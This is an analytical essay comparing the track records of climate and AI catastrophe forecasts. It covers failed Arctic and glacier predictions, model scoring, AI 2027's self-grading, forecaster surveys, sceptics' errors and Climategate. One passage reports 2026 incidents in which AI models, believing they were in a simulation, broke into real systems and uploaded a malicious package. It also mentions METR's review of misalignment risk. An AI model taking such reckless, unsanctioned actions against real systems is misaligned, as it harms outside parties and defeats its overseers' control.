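Five entries are forecasts that the Arctic Ocean would have no summer ice by 2013, 2014, 2015, 2016 or 2018. Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remains in September. Even in 2012, the lowest year on record up to 2025, about 3.4 million remained, so all five forecasts failed by a wide margin.

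Most of the failed forecasts assumed that a short, steep trend would continue. Arctic summer sea ice shrank abruptly in 2007, and Wieslaw Maslowski of the US Naval Postgraduate School projected from the rate of loss that it would nearly disappear by 2016, give or take three years. Al Gore told the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009 that Maslowski's work suggested a 75% chance of an ice-free summer within five to seven years. Maslowski said he did not know where that figure came from. In 2013, Peter Wadhams, a sea ice specialist at Cambridge, was still predicting an ice-free summer in 2015. The decline then slowed, partly because of natural variation and partly because thin ice grows back faster in winter than thick ice.

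Climate models underestimated the loss of Arctic sea ice, whereas Wadhams greatly overestimated it. In 2007 Julienne Stroeve and colleagues showed that the ice had shrunk faster than in nearly all the simulations prepared for that year's IPCC report.

In March 2000 David Viner, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, told the *Independent* that within a few years winter snowfall would be "a very rare and exciting event" in Britain, and that children would not know what snow was. December 2010 was the coldest in the United Kingdom for a century, and heavy snow closed thousands of schools. Viner was right that snowfall would decline over the long term, and in the same article he expected occasional heavy snow to cause chaos in 20 years' time, but his forecast for the 2000s was wrong.

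The IPCC's error was worse, because governments treat its reports as the most reliable summary of the science. In the volume on impacts in its 2007 assessment, the IPCC wrote that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", was very high if warming continued at the current rate. It cited a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article about one Indian glaciologist's opinion. A 1996 study with similar wording gives the year 2350, so a misprint may also have contributed.

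Glaciologists calculated in 2010 that the claim would require the ice to melt about 25 times as fast as it had between 1960 and 1999, which is physically absurd. The passage also put the glaciers' area at 500,000 square kilometres, more than ten times their real size. At least one reviewer had questioned the claim before publication, but the authors left it in. The IPCC withdrew it in January 2010 and later tightened its rules on sources. The volume on physical science, which ice specialists had helped write, never contained the claim. This error is better evidence against official climate science than anything Ebell and Milloy mention. They presumably left it out because 2035 has not arrived.

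### Twelve years, and Greta Thunberg's five

The "twelve years" in Trump's September post come from another IPCC report, published in October 2018. It found that keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting the world's net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030, and to zero by around 2050. The *Guardian*'s headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". In January 2019 the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world was going to end in 12 years "if we don't address climate change". Trump's version left out that condition and said everyone would be dead. Ocasio-Cortez later mocked people who had taken her statement literally.

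The report's own claim has held up so far. Emissions have not fallen, and 1.5°C is slipping out of reach, as the IPCC said it would. According to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), warming peaks at about 1.7°C even in the lowest of the new emissions scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment.

A statement by Greta Thunberg went through similar changes. The Issues & Insights editorial against Coxon quotes her as saying in 2018 that climate change "will wipe out humanity" unless people gave up fossil fuels within five years. Her tweet, which Full Fact's *Greta Thunberg didn't predict the world would end in June 2023* reproduces, began with "A top climate scientist is warning that". She was quoting the first paragraph of an article on the website Grit Post. The scientist, James Anderson of Harvard, told the Associated Press in 2023 that this was "a total distortion of what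 I said or meant" (O'Rourke 2023, *Social media posts distort 2018 Greta Thunberg tweet*).

The five years were a deadline for giving up fossil fuels, and the tweet gave no date for extinction. Donald Trump Jr. joked on 21 June 2023 that "there's still time" for the world to end that day. Thunberg still passed on an extreme claim without checking it, and no IPCC report supports it. Anderson isn't fully reliable either. *Forbes* reported him saying in the same period that the chance of any permanent Arctic ice remaining after 2022 was "essentially zero", which was another failed Arctic forecast.

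### Forty-eight expired forecasts

Lists of famous failures leave out forecasts that nobody remembers. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now*, searched more systematically and collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 had failed. Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) reports that the catastrophe was on average 22 years away in forecasts made before 2000 and 21 years away in those made afterwards, though it should have been getting closer if the forecasters had been tracking a real event.

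Rode points out that truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure", but many people would survive a flooded city or a mass famine and could confirm that the forecast came true. So the 48 failed forecasts are still a good reason to ignore the next date that the same forecasters confidently predict. Rode singles out Ehrlich and Prince Charles, who repeated such warnings with great certainty, and says the prince set a new date when an old one passed.

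The study also helps explain why the public remembers the worst forecasts. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their predictions, but non-scientists did so in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts with no stated uncertainty had more results in internet searches. Someone who learned about climate change from the most visible predictions would therefore have heard mainly from non-scientists.

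Fischbeck distinguishes between predicting a climate event and predicting its consequences for people. Scientists can use physics to predict roughly how far the sea will rise, but whether the rise floods a city also depends on whether anyone builds a wall. Forecasters of catastrophe have usually been wrong about how people would respond, as Ehrlich was about farmers.

### Scoring the models

Global temperature is a fairer test of climate science, because modellers published numbers in advance that can be checked against measurements. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with five temperature records running to 2017. They counted a projection as consistent with the record if uncertainty in the measurements and the trend could explain the difference between the two.

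Ten of the 17 were consistent. Four had too much warming and three had too little.

This comparison is harsh on a modeller who understood the climate but misjudged how much fuel people would burn. Suppose that both the model and the real climate warm by 0.5°C for every extra watt of heat per square metre. If the modeller expects two extra watts and only one arrives, the model forecasts 1°C of warming, twice the actual 0.5°C, even though its physics is correct.

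Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming with the change in forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the planet. For each model and for the real world, they calculated

3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The answer is how much the planet would warm by the time carbon dioxide had gradually doubled. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent. Two were too sensitive. The other, from Rasool and Schneider's 1971 paper, was not sensitive enough.

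The most famous case is the projection James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Senate in 1988. His middle scenario, which he thought perhaps the most plausible, projected about 54% more warming than occurred. It also overestimated the rise in forcing by 27%, mainly because he expected more methane and more of the gases that the ozone treaty later restricted. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so roughly half the error came from overestimating the gases, and the model was perhaps 20% too sensitive. That sensitivity is still consistent with the real climate, given the uncertainty in the measurements. But critics are right that the forecast Hansen gave the senators predicted too much warming.

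Hansen could not have made up this excuse afterwards, because he had published the gas concentrations he assumed and other people measured the real ones. But the test covers only the global average temperature, not droughts or storms. Some 1970s models were also right partly by luck. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which offset that error. Still, several of them correctly projected substantial warming when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades.

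### The worst-case scenario

Since about 2011 the argument over emissions has centred on a scenario called RCP8.5, named for its radiative forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use grows fivefold by the end of the century. The IPCC's 2013 report projected about 4.3°C of warming under it. The scenario's designers chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of scenarios with no climate policy, but many later studies called it "business as usual", as if it were the likely outcome.

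In April 2026 the group that designs scenarios for the next round of climate modelling dropped emissions that high as "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Trump wrote in May that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". McSweeney and colleagues reply that the IPCC does not design scenarios and did not announce this change, and that a scenario is not a forecast. Their last point is correct but a little too convenient, because many scientists had used this scenario as a forecast.

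The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* argues that the emissions scenario misinformed many costly regulations. The criticism is fair where officials estimated a rule's benefits by comparing it with a future that was never likely. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, agree that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible. In 2020, Hausfather and Peters had asked colleagues to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome.

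They disagree with the institute about what the change means. Without further climate policy, the average scenario in the research literature led to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and the new medium scenario leads to about 2.8°C. They credit policy and technology with this 0.7°C difference, not with the 1.7°C between the medium scenario and RCP8.5. Nobody can observe the world without those policies, so the 0.7°C is an estimate. The medium scenario still carries about a 2% chance of 4°C or more, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected.

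### Which AI forecasts could people score?

Climate modellers had two advantages: physicists had measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat long before anyone built a climate model, and both the gas and the temperature are easy to track. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power. A language model's error at predicting text falls fairly smoothly as developers train it with more computing power. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

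AI forecasters could therefore separate how much more capable AI becomes for a given increase in computing power from how much computing power companies will buy, as Hausfather and colleagues did with the equivalent claims about climate. Someone who expected a capability in 2027 and saw it in 2029 might have been right about the first and wrong about the second. They would get credit for that only if they had published the computing power they assumed in advance, as Hansen did with greenhouse gases. Sceptics who expect progress to level off could publish their projected curves too.

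But smooth curves for prediction error are a pattern researchers have observed, not a consequence of known physics, and they might bend. They also don't show which dangerous abilities a model will have. Researchers can forecast some of those abilities directly, such as the length of the software tasks models complete or how often models break out of a test environment, and check the forecasts within months.

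The claim that AI will cause human extinction requires predicting both what a system can do and whether it will escape control and kill people. No one has measured a relationship for the second prediction comparable to the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. An AI risk researcher with an excellent record on capabilities would deserve to be believed about capabilities, but would still have to argue that AI will escape control and kill people.

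## The forecasting record of AI risk researchers and their critics

AI risk researchers have made predictions that failed, though fewer than their critics think. Several of the statements that critics cite were requests for caution rather than forecasts. Most forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress, and some sceptics who expected progress to stop were much further off.

| Statement | Kind | Position in December 2026 |
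|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back GPT-2 (2019) | Precaution | Little known misuse of GPT-2 followed |
| Open letter asks for a six-month pause (2023) | Precaution | Nobody paused; the letter gave no date for a disaster |
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology by 2010 (1999) | Dated prediction | Failed |
| Yudkowsky: AI beyond the human level by 2020 (2001) | Dated prediction | Failed |
| Yudkowsky: at least a 16% chance of AI winning mathematics gold by 2025 (2021) | Stated probability | The event happened |
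| Yudkowsky: superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone (2023) | Conditional forecast | Condition not met |
| *AI 2027*: runaway progress during 2027 (2025) | Dated scenario | Not yet due; progress is somewhat behind it |

### GPT-2 and the pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news stories and spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. Headline writers reduced this to an AI "too dangerous to release". OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

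OpenAI worried that fraudsters would use GPT-2, but it had not claimed that the model could cause a catastrophe. The worry was premature because GPT-2 wrote too poorly to help fraudsters much, though they did adopt its successors. Delaying the full release by nine months was a precaution with few drawbacks.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The signatories asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but gave neither a date nor a probability for losing it. More powerful models have since arrived and civilisation has continued, but this would refute only a prediction that GPT-4's immediate successors would end it. Critics can still argue that the pause would have achieved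 little, as Amodei now does.

Around the end of 2024 Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had proved false. Nobody sent one that met her standard. The search was weak, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them shared her views. It did turn up some embarrassing proposals. In 2023 a think tank called The Future Society had recommended strict controls, including a possible halt to development, for a class of models that began at 10^23 computing operations. Companies had already released models above that threshold without disaster. Hastings-Woodhouse conceded that such low thresholds make people sound as if they are crying wolf, although a call for regulation is not a prediction of doom.

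### Yudkowsky's dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky made predictions with dates, and they failed. In 1999, aged about 20, he guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he thought his own small institute could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He was hopeful about this because he then expected superintelligence to rescue people from nanotechnology. He has since disowned his writing from those years.

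These failed predictions are better evidence against Yudkowsky than *The Population Bomb* is, because he made them himself, about nearly the same subject and with the same confidence. They are a good reason to distrust any date he gives. He now mostly refuses to give dates, which Hastings-Woodhouse described as either to his credit or a huge cop-out.

Yudkowsky's later record includes a success. In 2021 he and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, each wrote down the probability that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano less than 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about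 two to one on questions of this kind. One result doesn't justify a stronger preference, and it isn't evidence about whether superintelligence would kill people.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast that AI risk researchers have produced. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company automates its programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone a few years later, and in the other, a group of people keeps control. *AI 2027* presents the scenario as its writers' "best guess". One of them, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *50* (2026) that they had found no good scenarios that followed the story all the way through.

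Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, had a good forecasting record. In 2021 he wrote a similar story about the years up to 2026. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, describes that story as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of what then happened. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of the world. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that reporters had compared two different quantities. The year 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year, while the newer figures were medians, the year by which the probability reaches 50%. A median can fall well after the mode if there is a long tail of later possibilities, and Kokotajlo's was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. His forecast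 did move later during 2025, but by less than the reports implied. *AI 2027* is partly to blame for the confusion, since it put the mode in its title and, as the follow-up admits, the medians were not reported prominently.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. It had expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted improvement. Its prediction for OpenAI's revenue was nearly right, at $18 billion a year against an actual rate of about $20 billion.

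Forecasters who grade their own predictions can make generous choices. For example, the length of coding tasks that models could complete grew at 66% of the pace on a graph the writers had originally shared. But the graph contained an error, and the growth was 104% of the pace in a central projection from their model. A grader could therefore call this prediction a miss or a hit, depending on the comparison used. For their overall figure, though, the writers rejected a more generous method that would have given them 75% or 84%.

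By August 2026 the gap had narrowed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It also lists clear misses: China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, the leading companies were less secure than in the scenario, and a survey measure of public concern had barely moved.

The update includes a simple formula that outsiders can check. Suppose AI makes a company's programmers *u* times as fast today, and the extra speed, *u* − 1, doubles every *d* months. After *t* months, the speed-up will be

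1 + (*u* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Kokotajlo's central estimates are a speed-up of *u* = 2 in August 2026 and a doubling time of *d* = 5 months. He thinks a company would rather fire all its programmers than give up AI once the speed-up reaches about 20. On these estimates, that takes 21 months, until about May 2028. The date moves to about May 2029 if the true speed-up in August 2026 was only 1.2, or to early 2030 if the doubling time is ten months. Most of the evidence for fast doubling comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

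The writers now say that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which makes the dates conditional forecasts. If the predicted events don't happen by those dates, the writers should have to show that someone slowed development, and by how much.

### Forecasters who expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate hundreds of probabilities about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability that each group assigned to the progress that actually occurred.

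| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters also gave a much lower median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, 0.38% compared with 3% among AI experts. The institute found almost no correlation between individuals' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the superforecasters' larger errors on AI progress are little evidence that they were wrong about extinction too. The short-run questions also covered topics such as hydrogen prices and bioweapons, which made them a poor test of judgment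 about AI in particular. The forecasters didn't underestimate all technology, since they expected far more progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred.

A second survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, more directly tested people who fear AI. Three-quarters of its 421 forecasters thought that AI able to do every job had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. If such people habitually exaggerate, their forecasts for the end of 2025 should have been too high.

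| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Security competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated software and public concern, underestimated hacking and revenue, and were almost exactly right on mathematics. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. This is a respectable record with no consistent bias towards alarm.

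Experts have continued to underestimate progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Spread evenly over the 15 years, that would be a 4% chance in any one year. A year later, in November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis. In spring 2026 the same panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, and a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

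These results weaken one argument that critics base on failed predictions, that AI risk researchers always expect too much of the technology, but none of them shows that AI is dangerous.

### Sacks's list, sixteen months later

David Sacks made several claims when he declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong," and most have held up reasonably well. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces them in full.

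| Sacks's claim in August 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No single model has raced away from the rest | Still true of the models that companies have released |
| Models are specialising and none is becoming all-knowing | Mixed; companies have different strengths, but general models keep improving in most fields |
| Several American companies compete, so there is no monopoly | Still true |
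| Open-source models offer most of the capability at much lower cost | Broadly true; they remain some months behind |
| Specialised applications will share the work with general models | Many exist, but this has little to do with extinction |
| Models cannot set their own objectives, and people must prompt and check them | Much weaker than it was |
| Predictions of mass job loss are overhyped | No mass unemployment; economists disagree about the effect on young workers |

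Sacks was right that the race between AI companies was close. *AI 2027* imagined the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but its writers conceded in early 2026 that the true lead was more like 0 to 2 months. Sacks was also right about open-source models. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by 2027. The scorecard finds three of the essay's predictions on track and one clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade.

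But *AI 2027* had predicted a "rapid take-off" in 2027, so Sacks was too early when he declared that it had failed to happen. He also argued that companies could not keep overtaking one another if a take-off had happened. That is true only if one company takes off alone. If AI speeds up research everywhere at once, as Amodei believes it has begun to do, the companies could all accelerate and still stay close enough to overtake one another.

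*Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) cited a survey that showed layoffs rising sharply in July 2025. One month's rise is weak evidence for or against forecasts of unemployment, which are separate from forecasts of extinction.

The claim about objectives matters most for safety, and events in 2026 weakened it. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged that the models' behavior was misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It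 found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

Sacks could point out that people still chose the task, which was to hack something. This limits what the incidents show about extinction. The models did not try to seize power or harm anyone, and the testers' mistake made the break-ins possible. But the incidents show that a model can take harmful steps nobody wanted while pursuing an assigned goal, and that its developers may not notice in time. AI risk researchers had predicted both, and both are part of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. That argument also requires a system capable of defeating every human attempt to stop it.

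In October 2026, METR, a group that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". People who think the extinction warnings are exaggerated can cite METR's conclusion about the models of July 2026, but its reasoning offers little reassurance about later models, because AI companies are spending heavily to make them more capable.

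### Sceptics who expected a stall

Sceptics have made failed predictions too. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text, not even "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it. OpenAI's models could answer questions about such situations within the year.

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu checked the forecasts of Zitron, one of the most widely cited AI sceptics. Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was a dying company, and that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025, Google's by 15% and Microsoft's by 17%. Zitron called a forecast of 500 million users for Google's Gemini "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", but Gemini reached 750 million. He also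 said repeatedly in 2024 and 2025 that language models could not, for fundamental reasons, improve much further, but they did.

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, read the posts behind them and removed any that events could not disprove. The predictions were not a random sample, and Luu expects the audit to contain errors. Other critics had counted Zitron's forecast of OpenAI's collapse as a failure, but Luu fairly left it out because Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which was almost certain to be true.

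After several misses, Zitron wrote that putting dates on his predictions wasn't very useful. Yudkowsky also grew wary of dates after his early dated predictions failed. Avoiding dates protects both forecasters from embarrassment and leaves their audiences with less to check.

Not every sceptic did badly. In early 2024 Gary Marcus predicted that the year would bring several models at about the level of GPT-4, a price war and no reliable fix for false answers, and he was largely right. A sceptic can do well over one year by expecting modest change. Similarly, the simplest rule in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which assumed no change, did better than individual forecasters.

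El Louadi (2025) makes the most direct attempt to refute *AI 2027* with evidence in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that sixty years of research have produced no case of sustained self-improvement. El Louadi points to smooth growth in performance, and to research spending that rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while annual gains on the MMLU test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

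Neither pattern is good evidence of a stall. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit, however capable they become. El Louadi produced the smooth curve by putting the growth in computing power into an established formula for how performance improves with it. This method would produce a smooth curve even if AI had begun to improve itself, so the curve can't rule that out.

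The timing is a bigger problem, because *AI 2027* did not predict a take-off by November 2025, when El Louadi finished the paper. Seeing no take-off by then was almost as likely if the scenario was right as if it was wrong, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change anyone's confidence in the scenario. El Louadi concedes that data to 2025 can't rule out later acceleration, but still calls the verdict "unambiguous". El Louadi is more persuasive when objecting that nobody has demonstrated the later steps towards extinction, and when asking governments to attend to harms that people can already observe.

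### When is a warning "crying wolf"?

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, notes that people now use "crying wolf" for anyone who is openly alarmed about something that turns out fine, although the boy in the fable was lying. She thinks this discourages useful warnings. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as responding to an alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one attack. Grace recognises that this reasoning could excuse endless alarms, so she proposes collecting people's predictions and scoring them.

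A standard method is the Brier score, which averages

(*p* − *o*)²

over many predictions, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Imagine three people who each judge the same ten dangers.

| Probability given to each danger | Score if none occurs | Score if one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
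| 90% | 0.81 | 0.73 |

A forecaster who gives each of ten dangers a 10% chance scores only slightly worse than someone who dismissed them all if none occurs, and scores better if even one does. A forecaster who was nearly certain of all ten scores very badly whether none or only one occurs. A fair audience would judge warnings this way, but that requires many predictions whose outcomes can be checked, and predictions of extinction can't provide them.

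One reader objected that false alarms also burden the shepherd's neighbours. A wolf attack might be a hundred times as bad for him as raising an alarm, but only ten times as bad for them as getting out of bed. It would then make sense for him to raise a twentieth false alarm and for them to ignore the twenty-first. AI warnings have a similar problem when the people giving them expect others to bear most of the burden of slowing down.

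Hastings-Woodhouse advises emphasising uncertainty, presenting strict policies as precautions against a possibility, and making fewer and less specific forecasts of when AI will become dangerous. The first two suggestions would make warnings more accurate. The third would leave Grace with less to score, and it would help careless forecasters as much as careful ones. Hastings-Woodhouse does accept that it will be fair to say the movement as a whole cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared within ten years, by about 2035.

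A commenter replied that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action, and that overconfidence loses credibility mainly with technical people, who matter less than voters and officials. This may be true of politics in the short run, but Trump's posts, which are aimed at voters, rely on confident climate deadlines that passed. Experiments can test whether stating a probability makes a warning less persuasive. Newspapers around the world repeated Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%", which suggests that it need not.

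## How climate scientists answered the charge of alarmism

Critics have accused climate scientists of exaggerating since at least the late 1980s, so they have had far more practice at answering the charge than AI risk researchers have. Some of the climate scientists' answers were accurate but persuaded few people, and at least one cost the scientist who tried it a lot of money.

### Publishing the score

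The simplest way to answer the charge that forecasts fail is to publish old ones alongside what happened. RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, keeps a page that compares models with observations, and Hausfather and colleagues did the same for 17 old projections in a journal article.

Such comparisons are good evidence about the models, but they haven't ended the argument. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five well-known critics of mainstream climate science, who argued that the models run too hot and cited the American Corn Belt as one example. Dessler and Kopp (2025), in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, reply that the Corn Belt covers less than 1% of the planet, and that across the Northern Hemisphere the models are as likely to underestimate warming as to overestimate it. Even an unbiased model will overestimate warming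 in about half of all regions, so a critic can find many examples of a model running hot.

A published score protects against this only if the forecaster chose the measure beforehand. A published score also gives opponents a list of misses. Critics can cite Hansen's 1988 projection because he stated it clearly enough for anyone to check.

### Correcting mistakes

In November 2009 an Indian government paper questioned how fast Himalayan glaciers were retreating, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, called the paper "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC had to withdraw its own claim that the glaciers could vanish by 2035.

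The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review how the panel worked. The council reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall, but the IPCC had responded to its errors slowly and inadequately. It recommended giving review editors more authority, adopting a policy on conflicts of interest and limiting the chair to one assessment. The IPCC adopted most of the recommendations within two years and set up a formal procedure for handling alleged errors, though Pachauri stayed on as chair for a second assessment.

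No later IPCC report has contained an error as notorious as the glacier claim. This is only mild evidence that the new procedures helped, because such errors were already rare. The procedures also require a lot of work. The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science received more than 78,000 review comments, which all had to be answered.

### Climategate

Also in November 2009, weeks before a UN climate conference in Copenhagen, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and put more than 1,000 emails online. The police never found out who did it. Bloggers, and then newspapers, called the affair Climategate.

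The most quoted email dates from 1999. Phil Jones, the unit's director, wrote that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". Mike was Michael Mann, an American climate scientist known for the "hockey stick" graph of temperatures over the past thousand years. The trick was to plot thermometer readings together with temperatures estimated from tree rings and other natural records. The decline was in the temperatures estimated from some northern tree rings, which suggested cooling after 1960 while thermometers showed warming. Jones replaced the later tree-ring data with thermometer readings in a graph for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report. In doing so he hid a reason to wonder how reliably tree rings record the temperatures of earlier centuries, but many people wrongly supposed that he was hiding a fall in temperature.

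Other emails were harder to defend. After a request under Britain's freedom of information law, Jones asked Mann to delete correspondence about an IPCC report. He also thought two papers were poor and wrote that he would keep them out of that report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". The report discussed both papers in the end.

At least half a dozen official bodies in Britain and the United States investigated, and none found that the scientists had fabricated data. The most thorough British inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, reported in July 2010 that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. It also criticised a consistent lack of openness and called the 1999 graph misleading. Britain's information regulator thought the university had mishandled requests for data, but the time limit for prosecuting anyone had passed.

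Pennsylvania State University, where Mann then worked, found "no substance to the allegation" against him, and the National Science Foundation found no research misconduct. D.C. Superior Court's *Omnibus Order on Defendants' Post-Trial Motions* (2025) quotes both findings, along with testimony from Rand Simberg, a blogger who rejected them. Simberg said that Penn State's investigators would naturally want to protect a colleague and their university. He discounted the foundation's report partly because he believed politics infects any government report. The first objection is reasonable, but the second would dismiss every government report regardless of its evidence.

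### What the emails did to trust and attention

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared two national surveys of Americans, one from 2008 and one from around New Year 2010, about six weeks after the emails appeared. Between the surveys, the share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell from 83% to 74%.

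The emails can explain only part of this. About three in ten people had heard of them, and roughly half of those said the story had reduced their trust in scientists, or about one American adult in seven. Even that may overstate the emails' effect, because people who already distrusted climate scientists could cite them as a reason. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the loss of trust occurred mainly among conservatives and people with a strongly individualistic outlook. They also considered the recession, a new president and Congress, shrinking media coverage and an unusual winter as causes of the wider decline.

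William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith instead measured public interest through Google searches. Searches that suggested scepticism, such as "global warming hoax", jumped when the emails appeared and again after the glacier error, but soon fell back. According to Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014), such searches were more common in the year before these events than in the year after.

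| | Leiserowitz and colleagues | Anderegg and Goldsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Two surveys of Americans | Ten years of Google searches, worldwide and in the US |
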